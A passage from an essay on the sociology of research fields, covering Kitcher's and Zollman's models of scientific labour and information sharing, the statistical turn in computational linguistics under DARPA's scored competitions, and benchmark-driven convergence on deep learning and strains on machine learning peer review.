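With 100 chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the chance of finding the structure is 60% if they all use X-rays and 89.4% if 53 use X-rays and 47 build models.

Now suppose each chemist wants a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first person to switch to models would have a chance of nearly 3%. Others follow until nobody can gain by switching, which leaves 68 on X-rays and 32 on models. The group's chance of success is then 88.7%, almost as high as with the best possible split. Kitcher concludes that selfish researchers can serve their field better than high-minded ones who all back the most promising idea.

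The result can fail if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considers a formula in which the chance of success grows slowly at first, then quickly. If models need 30 people to reach their full potential, somebody who switched alone would have a 0.1% chance of the prize, so each person stays with X-rays. If a laboratory director moves ten people together, each has about a 0.8% chance, which makes the move worthwhile. Kitcher therefore sees some value in directors who can redirect a whole laboratory.

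The effect of an influx depends on whether this critical mass grows with the field. In Kitcher's formula it is a fixed fraction of the community, so large communities get stuck on one method more easily. But if 30 people were still enough in a field of 1,000, X-rays would be so crowded that each person using them would have only a 0.06% chance of the prize, and somebody could do better by switching to the neglected method, even if nobody else did.

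Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but rival camps in a preparadigmatic field may not agree on one. The prize also comes only at the end, while grants come up for renewal every few years. A researcher willing to accept a 3% chance of fame may not be able to stay employed long enough to finish the work.

### When shared results mislead

Researchers also choose problems by watching how other people's work turns out. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how this can lead a group to abandon the better option. In its example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test the new treatment, and the other two keep working on the old one, whose success rate everyone already knows.

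Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests come out slightly badly. The researchers would expect such a result 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse, so the chance of two bad results here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If everyone hears both results, the four probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is worth testing, so nobody will discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only their own result, they would still have put the probability at 0.56 and run another test.

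Zollman simulated groups of various sizes in which researchers compared treatments and saw results only from the people they were linked to. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often than groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results. In a 2010 version with a wider range of possible beliefs, stubborn researchers could also keep a group from giving up too early.

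Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in this way. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most researchers to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. By the usual account, few people looked again until Robin Warren saw it in 1979, a discovery for which he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize.

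However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sharing does harm only in a small range of cases. In the 2007 simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% cut the advantage of limited sharing to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% the advantage disappeared. It was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% when researchers saw only their neighbours' results. But full sharing took 20 rounds on average, while limited sharing took 1,977.

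On these figures, an influx should make a field less likely to settle on a wrong answer, because more people collect more data. That holds only if the newcomers' evidence is independent, since three hundred newcomers who all use the same dataset add less evidence than three hundred who work independently. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* describes research on claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised communities, where a few scientists wrote several papers on the same claim, were much less likely to hold up in later experiments than claims from less centralised ones. The centralised communities were also more likely to use the same methods and literature.

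The simulated doctors could measure success accurately if they ran enough trials. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated researchers who lacked that advantage. In 2,301 simulations, these researchers built theories of an artificial world and judged them only by the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could check the theories against the world itself. When the simulated researchers strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful, the worst quarter of theories improved, the best quarter got worse, and the average hardly changed. The researchers discarded bad ideas efficiently but ended up with similar theories and missed better ones.

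This is a better model of a preparadigmatic field, though it is still only a simulation. It suggests that an influx of people who copy visible successes would raise the standard of ordinary work while making outstanding work rarer.

Rosenstock and colleagues argue that other remedies are better than hiding results. A field can demand more data before it drops an idea, or keep some stubborn or exploratory researchers who test ideas that look unpromising. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, likewise found that simulated mavericks made followers more productive, so a mixture of the two often worked best. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups also did better when members adopted any solution that improved on their own instead of always copying the best one available. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient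 Diversity in Science?*, warn that measures to preserve a variety of ideas can delay agreement on one that works.

### The case for tractable problems

Newcomers have good reasons to start with problems they can finish. They find out within months whether their methods work, whereas somebody who spends ten years on a hard problem may never learn how close they came. People who work on simpler problems are also less likely to fool themselves. In Louis and Dubova's simulations, researchers' theories got worse as the artificial world became more complicated, but seemed just as good to them.

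Tractable problems also teach skills. Students who worked on oncogenes learned techniques they could use almost anywhere in biology. The former immunology student told Fujimura that he could always change subject later if the work proved unimportant. Hill and colleagues found that people who make large pivots often lack the new field's ordinary background knowledge, and newcomers in that position can learn some of it on a modest project at little risk.

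The results may also reveal the next question. Once researchers found oncogenes, the National Cancer Institute's director said that the major step would be to learn what switches them on and off. Sometimes the new tools made an old question easier to answer. A senior scientist who had long studied how radiation makes cells cancerous sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA techniques. The student could then test whether radiation altered the genes identified in the oncogene theory.

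But a field can run out of good uses for a method. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that researchers sensibly apply a method to the most suitable cases first, so later applications tend to yield less. The work can remain do-able long after the best cases are used up. A cancer researcher told Fujimura that the steps in his routine were obvious: identify a protein, copy its gene, then sequence it. He said he could always get money for sequencing, and that it would produce some information even if it did not solve the cancer problem. Wentworth has a similar worry about alignment researchers, whom he compares to people searching under a streetlight because they can see there.

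Cancer researchers had an outside check on their work, because they could see whether drugs based on it helped patients. Researchers without such a check could solve tractable problems for years before learning whether the answers were relevant to the hard ones.

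## Scored competitions and speech engineers in computational linguistics

Computational linguists study how computers can process human language. They had no outside check like the one in cancer research until the late 1980s, when a US defence agency began to organise scored competitions. The competitions attracted speech engineers, many of whom soon left, but their statistical methods took over the field in little more than ten years.

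### Hand-written rules and invented examples

In the 1980s most computational linguists tried to state the rules of language precisely enough for a computer to follow. Some designed grammar formalisms, notations for describing how words combine into sentences. Others wrote programs that worked out a sentence's structure or guessed what a speaker was planning. Researchers often argued from invented sentences. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012), software that sorted the field's papers by topic grouped words typical of such sentences, including John, Mary, dog and boy, into a topic of their own.

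Few of these researchers counted anything. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that any statistical model would rule out both "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, because probably neither had ever occurred in English, although only the first is grammatical. In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) recalls suggesting in the late 1970s that Kenneth Church, then a student at MIT, add probabilities to his grammar. Church replied by quoting one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." He later became a leading advocate of statistics.

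Funders were wary too, largely because of John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee he chaired saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. According to Hirst (2013), it recommended spending the money on computational linguistics instead. The US government stopped paying for translation research. In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, which made the work "an experience, not an experiment". According to Liberman, most American companies and universities then kept to very limited speech problems or left the subject.

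### A statistical method for speech and translation

IBM was an exception because its managers feared that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition was expected to need a great deal of it. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes the group that IBM set up in 1972 and that Frederick Jelinek soon led. Jelinek had spent ten years on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Lalit Bahl had the same training, and Robert Mercer was a newly graduated physicist. Only four of the early members knew anything about speech. IBM lent the group three linguists, but one of them never wrote the small grammar of English he had promised.

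The group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. A speaker intends some words W, and the recogniser receives a sound signal A. It should choose the words that are most probable given the signal. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can leave it out and pick the words with the largest P(A|W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. Engineers can estimate the first from recordings and the second from ordinary text.

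Suppose the recogniser has identified "the ship left", and the next word is either "port" or "pork". The speaker said "port", but the recording is unclear, and the probability of the sound is 0.5 if the word is "pork" and 0.3 if it is "port".

To estimate P(W), Jelinek's group predicted each word from the two before it. If "ship left" occurs 200 times in the training text and "port" follows it four times, the frequency is 0.02. "Pork" never follows it, but a probability of zero would be too drastic, since people constantly say things that did not occur in the training text. The group therefore mixed the frequencies for three-word sequences with those for pairs and single words. Let the weights be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose "port" follows "left" 1% of the time and makes up 0.02% of all words, while "pork" never follows "left" and makes up 0.01% of all words. Then

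P(port) = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.01502

P(pork) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001

Multiplying by 0.3 and 0.5 gives about 0.0045 for "port" and 0.000005 for "pork", so the recogniser rates "port" about 900 times as likely, without any rule about ships or grammar. Mixing frequencies also weakens Chomsky's argument, because two sentences that nobody has ever said can have different probabilities.

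In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. They treated a French sentence F as a garbled English sentence E, and looked for the E with the largest P(F|E) × P(E). Their examples came from the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which exist in both languages. Jelinek recalls that none of them spoke French when they began. A reviewer for the 1988 COLING conference rejected their first results, writing that "The crude force of computers is not science." The group still had a paper at that year's conference. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) cites an analysis that dates the field's statistical turn to that paper and one by Church from the same year.

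Jelinek used to joke that speech recognition improved whenever a linguist left the group. Yet he and his colleagues felt sure that some kind of grammar would do better than their crude three-word sequences. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences, so that a program could learn grammar from them. They had taken on the linguists' problem without adopting the linguists' idea of good evidence. They wanted quantity more than quality, and they preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators because they expected the mistakes to cancel out.

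### The common task method

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. He had to convince sceptics that it would avoid the waste and exaggeration Pierce had complained about. Jelinek's group already compared algorithms on fixed data sets with a fixed scoring method. Wayne made whole laboratories compete in the same way, which Liberman calls the common task method.

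The organisers define a task and a scoring formula, and give every team the same data for building a system. Each team then runs its system on new data whose answers the organisers withhold, because a program could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising them. In DARPA's programme, a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did the scoring.

Parts of the method predate DARPA's competitions. Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024) describes how two Bell Laboratories researchers collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people around 1960, and how one of them later mailed copies to anyone who asked. One recognition method got 19.6% of these shared characters right, although its inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on their own data. DARPA added a regular timetable, an official judge and research money.

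Many researchers disliked the method at first and said they felt as if they were back in kindergarten. They came to accept it, and according to Orr and Kang, some began testing their own systems every hour and some laboratories joined without DARPA funding. Liberman thinks the method also made the field easier to enter, because newcomers received a well-defined task and the data to attempt it, and gave funders proof of gradual progress. The method began as insurance against fraud, but the abstract of a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) suggests that its most important effects may have been easier entry and faster communication.

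Gradual progress is hard to see without a common test. Suppose a recogniser gets 40% of words wrong, and each year somebody finds a way to remove 5% of the remaining errors. The first improvement lowers the error rate from 40% to 38%. If each laboratory used its own recordings, nobody could tell whether the drop came from a better method or slightly clearer recordings. After twenty such improvements, the error rate is about 14%.

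In Kuhn's account, researchers get well-defined puzzles after somebody's achievement has won over the rival schools. DARPA set the puzzles before any achievement had done so. Engineers who had never studied linguistics could enter, and everyone could see how well their systems did, whatever they thought of the theory behind them, but only on the chosen task. Jelinek, a rival of an earlier defence-funded speech project, complains that it met its goals on sentences so predictable that the recogniser was in effect choosing between two equally likely words at each step. For the first task his own group set itself, the equivalent number was seven. Nobody could have told from the earlier project's success rate alone how predictable its sentences were.

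### What the teams had to do

The Message Understanding Conferences, or MUC, tested whether programs could extract facts from text. A US Navy research centre organised them with DARPA's support. After a trial in 1987, it held evaluations in 1989, 1991, 1992, 1993 and 1995. Programs read reports and filled in a template for each event. For a bombing, the template might have slots for the date, place, target and weapon. Researchers could attend only if they entered a system.

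Such a task needs two measures, precision and recall. Suppose the correct template has ten filled slots, and a program fills eight, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A program that fills slots only on strong evidence will have high precision and low recall, and one that also fills them on weak evidence will have the reverse. Neither measure depends on whether the program is based on a good theory of language, so a team could score well with a program that detects a few telling phrases and ignores the rest of the report.

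In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, people asked a computer about flights and fares, and the system had to find the answer in an airline database. DARPA ran evaluations every year from 1990 to 1994. Each system had to recognise the words and then work out what the traveller wanted, so a team needed both speech engineers and people who knew about language. Teams described their systems at workshops that DARPA held from 1989 to 1994 to bring the two communities together. The agency strongly encouraged everyone it funded to take part.

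### Following 11,000 authors

Anderson and colleagues looked for the effect of these programmes in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. The archive held about 13,000 papers from 1965 to 2008, by some 11,000 authors. Anderson's team excluded the few papers from before 1980. Software found 100 topics, each a set of words that tended to occur together. Two senior researchers named the topics and discarded 27 that meant nothing, such as lists of pronouns. A paper counted toward any topic that made up at least a tenth of it, and so did its authors.

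For each year, Anderson and colleagues counted the people who worked on each pair of topics. They then grouped years with similar patterns and found four periods. They also measured author retention by comparing who published in one three-year span with who published in the next.

| Period | Main work | Author retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Language understanding, grammar formalisms, dialogue | Low |
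| 1989–1994 | MUC, ATIS and speech recognition | Much higher |
| 1995–2001 | No stable pattern from year to year | Lower again, but above the 1980s |
| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, parsing, extracting facts and opinions from text | Rising to its highest level |

To see how one kind of work led to another, the researchers counted the authors who published on one topic in one three-year span and on another topic in the next. They grouped the 73 topics into nine clusters according to when authors moved in and out of them. In the early 1980s, authors moved mostly from early work on language understanding into classic linguistic subjects such as syntax and meaning. Around 1990, authors moved into the government-sponsored tasks.

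Some MUC participants went on to study evaluation measures and experimental methods. Others took up named entity recognition, finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. A separate group of topics formed around simple statistical tasks, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. Authors moved from these topics into statistical parsing and, by the mid-2000s, into translation and opinion analysis. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the competitions as a bridge between the older linguistic topics and the modern statistical ones.

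They measured retention as the number of authors who published in both spans divided by the number who published in either. If 100 people publish in the first span, 120 in the second and 60 in both, retention is 60/160, or 37.5%. This number falls when new people arrive as well as when old ones leave. A field that keeps all 100 of its authors and gains another 100 has a retention of only 50%. The rise in retention during the competitions therefore shows that people kept publishing, but it isn't evidence that outsiders had come in.

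The evidence for an influx is that, among authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 of the 50 who published most were speech recognition researchers. After the competitions ended, 16 of these 25 never published at the ACL's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mainly by moving from speech toward language. Because retention after 1994 remained above its 1980s level, Anderson and colleagues conclude that government sponsorship had a lasting positive effect.

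There clearly was an influx, but these numbers are only a rough guide to how many people changed field. The archive includes the proceedings of the DARPA workshops, so a speech engineer who reported on DARPA-funded work there would appear in it as a new author in computational linguistics. That engineer could then disappear from the archive when the workshops stopped, without having changed subject at either point. The study gives no departure rate for the other 25 authors, so it is hard to say whether losing 16 of the 25 speech researchers was unusual. It also chose people by how much they published over the whole period, which favours those who stayed, so the share of all arriving speech researchers who left may well have been higher than 64%.

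### People, money and methods

The engineers, DARPA's money and the scored tasks all arrived within a few years, so the archive can't show which of them changed the field. Anderson and colleagues attribute the rise in retention mainly to funding. They say the later level of retention may reflect the speech researchers who stayed or the new topics and methods developed during the competitions. In its summary of Liberman and Wayne's 2020 history, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, credits a combination of clear targets, several years of steady funding, the common task method, more data and faster computers.

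The engineers' ideas seem to have mattered more than their continued presence. Most of the prolific speech researchers who entered in 1989 had left by the late 1990s, yet the share of statistical papers kept growing. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reports that very few papers at ACL conferences were statistical in 1990, but almost all were a decade later. Incumbents and their students must have written many of these later statistical papers.

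Bob Moore was one such incumbent. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, he says that when he first heard Jelinek speak, in 1984, he was so used to formal grammars that he was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek often at DARPA and ACL events, and gradually changed his mind. Jelinek's group had also been teaching its methods in courses since 1980. Speech engineers had settled their own version of the argument before they arrived. Church and Mercer (1993) told computational linguists that speech researchers had reached a consensus for empirical methods over the previous 20 years.

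Incumbents also had practical reasons to listen. Church says that funding for AI had collapsed in the late 1980s, which made the field receptive to an approach that promised dependable results. The new methods were also fairly easy to learn. The Americans who competed with Soviet mathematicians could not easily have acquired the newcomers' skills in a few years, but a computational linguist could learn to count word sequences, and DARPA's tasks provided data to practise on and a reason to try. Incumbents who were willing to change how they worked could therefore adopt the newcomers' methods and keep their careers.

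### Church's complaint

Church had helped bring about the change but came to think it had gone too far. He and his allies had wanted to make room for a little statistical work, and in 1993 they founded a small workshop for it. By 2011 he found little room left for anything else. The field had narrowed by both of the earlier measures, at least at its main conferences, where papers without statistics had become scarce in absolute numbers as well as in share.

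Church did not regret the original choice. The field had been stuck on very hard problems, and his generation deliberately turned to simpler ones, which he called low-hanging fruit. He worried about what would happen after researchers had picked it. A model that looks at three words at a time cannot connect words that are far apart. In "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing", such a model must choose between "is" and "are" after seeing only "the hall", and will probably choose "is". Church admitted that attempts to handle these rarer cases usually caused more errors in common sentences than they fixed.

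Some omissions affected ordinary applications. Church describes comments by telephone operators at AT&T. Judges had marked some of them as good or bad for the company. A contemptuous phrase was good news if it described a competitor and bad news if it described AT&T. A program that scores each word separately and adds the scores cannot represent this, because whether the phrase counts as positive or negative depends on which company it describes. Programs for judging opinions therefore tended to rely on nouns and ignore the words that expressed the strongest feelings.

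Church also worried that many students graduated with a deep knowledge of one area, such as statistical translation, and little general linguistics. He found that three leading textbooks did not mention Pierce, whose attacks had shaped the field's history. Pierce had doubted scores as well as demonstrations, because a high percentage under favourable conditions reveals little about practical use. He wanted other scientists to judge science on its merits, and applications to be judged on speed, cost and quality. Wayne's competitions answered Pierce's charge of deceit, but Church thinks Pierce would have seen the constant scoring as a distraction from the central scientific questions.

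Defenders of the statistical approach can reply that it worked. According to Liberman, many small improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation usable in many applications by 2010, without any major breakthrough. Church had predicted that the 2010s might bring a return to grammar and logic. Instead, as Church and Liberman acknowledge, the next generation turned to neural networks, which learn from data with even less help from linguists. Today's language models, which also learn by predicting words, routinely handle sentences like the one about the keys. Church was right that methods based on short word sequences would reach a limit, but engineers got past it mostly with better learning methods and more data.

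This success is strong evidence that the engineers could build useful systems, but it does less to answer linguists' questions about how people learn a language or why languages share certain features, since a program can translate well without explaining either. Sparck Jones (1999) reviewed what computing had done for linguistics and found that most of the work belonged to computational linguistics itself and largely served practical demands.

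The history of neural networks also complicates the defence of scoring. Church and Liberman believe that shared benchmarks, which later spread to most AI research, helped neural networks gain acceptance by showing sceptics how well they worked. But the benchmarks could show this only because a few researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had kept developing neural networks after enthusiasm for them faded in the 1990s as other kinds of statistical learning grew.

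## Convergence on one approach in machine learning

Neural networks went from a minority interest to the main approach in AI within a few years of 2012. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this change to the benchmarks that AI researchers had used since the late 1980s to compare methods. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced scored competitions and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple, and analysed about 90,000 papers. They argue that clear scores let the field absorb talented people quickly but discouraged them from exploring alternatives to ever-larger neural networks. The field also grew enormously, and growth can concentrate researchers' attention even in fields without benchmarks.

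### From argument to scores

Most sciences rely on what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. Reviewers accept a paper, and over the following years other researchers decide whether to build on it. They weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much the work explains. In formal evaluation, someone chooses one or two qualities in advance and measures them in a standard way, as in a clinical trial. This produces quick results that are easy to interpret, but they cover only the chosen qualities.

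AI research from 1956 to the late 1980s had no effective evaluation of either kind. John McCarthy wanted to build intelligence from formal logic, Marvin Minsky from many simple modules, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon from the way people solve problems. They led three separate schools, and McCarthy later complained of "separate empires". Computers were too weak to test their theories on anything much harder than puzzles. DARPA gave a few elite groups millions of dollars with hardly any conditions. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched the speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness.

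In 2024 Koch and Peterson presented the collapse of AI funding in the late 1980s partly as a failure of organic evaluation. In a revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they describe AI's organic evaluation as weak to begin with. If so, AI's early history doesn't show that a young field needs scores, because its members had never properly tried organic evaluation.

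Koch and Peterson think DARPA's competitions gave newcomers a clear role as engineers who improve a score on a specific task. Everyone could recognise a small gain as routine progress and a large jump as an innovation worth copying. The arrival of speech engineers in computational linguistics fits this account. But Koch and Peterson counted papers by method rather than people by background, so their data can't show how much easier it became to enter the field.

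Benchmarks eventually narrowed AI research, but for about 25 years decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters. With the computers and data of the time, these methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose among them for other reasons that reviewers and theorists also cared about, such as ease of explanation or mathematical guarantees. Early papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose method A gets 80% of answers right after 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while method B gets 60% and then 95%. A learning curve shows that A is better when data are scarce. Tables of final scores have since largely replaced learning curves, and they would show only B's higher final accuracy.

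### How deep learning took over

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a competition based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with an error rate over ten percentage points lower than any other entry's. Its design was nearly the same as one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but training on graphics processors allowed it to have 60 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, where LeCun's network had about 10,000. Researchers concluded that they could keep raising their scores by enlarging the network and the dataset. Other methods benefited much less from extra data and computing power.

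Koch and Peterson searched papers from 14 leading conferences to estimate how many covered each of five approaches between 1993 and 2018. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson describe the other approaches as having effectively faded away, but on this evidence they shrank only as a share of AI research. Church, by contrast, found almost no room for non-statistical work at computational linguistics conferences.

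Careers and money both favoured deep learning. A researcher who needs a record score to publish does best to adjust the model that holds the current one. Koch and Peterson estimate that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies preferred dependable gains, and a scientist at Apple called adding data and computing power "the path of least resistance". Testing also relied heavily on a few organisations. Koch told AIhub in 2022 that about 12 institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

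In *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson add that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Nobody could easily explain how these networks reached their answers, so researchers found it hard to judge them by anything except their scores.

Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since they coexisted with a variety of methods for 25 years. AI research had also narrowed before it had benchmarks. According to Duede and Evans, the early successes of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. Both times, the approach that won suited the computers available, and early success brought in money. Benchmarks probably sped up the second narrowing, because researchers could see which method was ahead. Koch and Peterson can't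 measure by how much, because they have no comparison field with the same processors and data but no leaderboards.

### What size does without benchmarks

Newcomers probably did not start the move to deep learning. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for AI-assisted peer review, the NeurIPS conference received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 17,491 in 2024. Most of the growth therefore came after deep learning had taken off, and many of the new authors joined an approach that was already winning. Their arrival would shrink every other approach's share of the field without driving out the people already working on it.

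A large field may also concentrate on a few ideas for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. The papers covered 241 subjects, including surgery, mathematics and applied physics, most of which do not rank work on leaderboards. The table gives their results for electrical and electronic engineering as the field grew.

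| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared the order of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

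To see whether new papers replaced older work or extended it, Chu and Evans used a disruption score. For any paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If a is 30, b is 10 and c is 60, the score is 20/100, or 0.2. A positive score means that most researchers who cite the paper no longer cite the work it was based on. Chu and Evans estimate that 49% of papers have positive scores in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 27% in one that publishes 10,000, and 13% in one that publishes 100,000.

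They attribute these patterns mainly to overload. Readers with too many papers to consider each on its merits make sense of new work by relating it to famous papers. Authors learn to present their ideas as extensions of those papers, and an idea that doesn't fit is less likely to get published or read. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that they crowd one another out before any can spread across the field. Experienced researchers cite famous papers more often when their field is larger, which supports the overload explanation because it suggests the pattern isn't just a habit of younger generations.

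Deep learning does not fit this theory well, because it displaced established methods in a field that was already large. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, suggests an exception for tools that individuals or small laboratories can easily check for themselves, such as deep learning. Benchmarks allow this kind of check, and in 2012 one may have helped neural networks overcome the advantage of better-known methods. Since then, the size of the field and the use of benchmark scores have both favoured deep learning, so their effects are hard to separate.

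### Whether citations measure progress

The citation patterns could partly be a statistical effect of field size. Suppose one paper averages 10 citations a year and another averages 12. Chance will often reverse their order in a given year, but it almost never would in a field a hundred times larger, where they averaged 1,000 and 1,200. The list of top papers would therefore look more stable in a large field even if readers behaved the same way as in a small one. The disruption score has a similar weakness. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them, which lowers the score. If reference lists got longer as fields grew, scores would fall even if papers stayed just as original.

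Convergence could also cause a field to grow. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that small, new fields explore until they find a productive set of ideas, which then allows them to grow. They found that field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other explanations.

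A field that keeps citing the same papers can still advance. The most-cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 description of a way to measure protein, has held that position every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that nobody would call the field stagnant. AI research since 2013 has been both unusually concentrated and unusually productive. Researchers may also make progress within specialities too small for Chu and Evans's study to distinguish. The study offers strong evidence that attention is more concentrated in large fields, but much weaker evidence that large fields learn more slowly.

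### Writing and reviewing in a crowded field

Researchers started to worry about the quality of machine learning papers early in the boom. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described four bad habits: presenting guesses as explanations, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words that claim too much. For example, several teams credited their better scores to new network designs, but when other researchers tuned the training settings of all the networks equally carefully, a design hardly changed since 1997 scored best. Researchers also wrote "reading comprehension" when they meant accuracy on a particular set of questions. A program could answer 73% of the questions in one such set by looking at a single sentence.

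Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers and poor incentives might be to blame, but they called this speculation. Their examples can't show that newcomers wrote worse papers, because they took most of the examples from established researchers, including some from their own work, to avoid harming students. They also quoted a similar complaint from 1976 and said that standards of reproducibility had improved over the previous decade.

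Some of the same incentives remain. An experienced colleague advised Lipton, then a doctoral student, to add equations because they tend to impress reviewers. Arguing from experience rather than measurement, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position* that reviewers still mistake complexity and scale for depth, which favours large laboratories over people with a simple idea and a small experiment.

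The number of papers is better documented. According to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, received about 490 submissions in 2017 and 19,525 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the 2027 conference looks set to receive more than 60,000. Benchmarks had made the field easier to enter, but the organisers now allow each author at most 20 submissions and, because qualified reviewers are scarce, restrict authors who have never published at a major venue. Not all of the growth comes from new people. *Rejoinder* (2026), an article about peer review at the ICML conference, partly attributes it to researchers' use of AI to produce papers faster.

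Conferences have found more reviewers, but not enough experienced people to supervise them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2025 submissions to ICLR rose by 60% and the list of reviewers doubled. The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, rose by only 32%, so submissions per area chair increased from 11.6 to 14.1. In 2026, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. These totals do not measure how well the reviewers knew the subject or how long they spent on each paper.

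It is less clear that growth has made decisions worse. NeurIPS has twice sent some submissions to two separate committees. Both times, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee (*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*), although submissions had grown more than fivefold between the experiments. If committees accepted a quarter of papers at random, three quarters of the list would change, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. Reviewing was already unreliable before most of the growth. The second experiment took place in 2021, and submissions have more than doubled since.

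Heavy workloads may also make reviewers rely more on benchmarks, since checking a table of scores takes less time than assessing an unfamiliar argument. An influx could therefore strengthen the effect that Koch and Peterson describe, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks settled disputes that researchers had not resolved by argument. In DARPA's first speech competition, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules. The following year, with five more teams taking part, the statistical approach won decisively. ImageNet later settled a similar dispute in favor of neural networks, which now underlie nearly all leading AI systems, including the language models that more than a billion people use. Koch and Peterson, who dislike some consequences of this convergence on one approach, concede that it brought AI closer to the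 field's original goal of general intelligence than the free exploration of earlier decades had.

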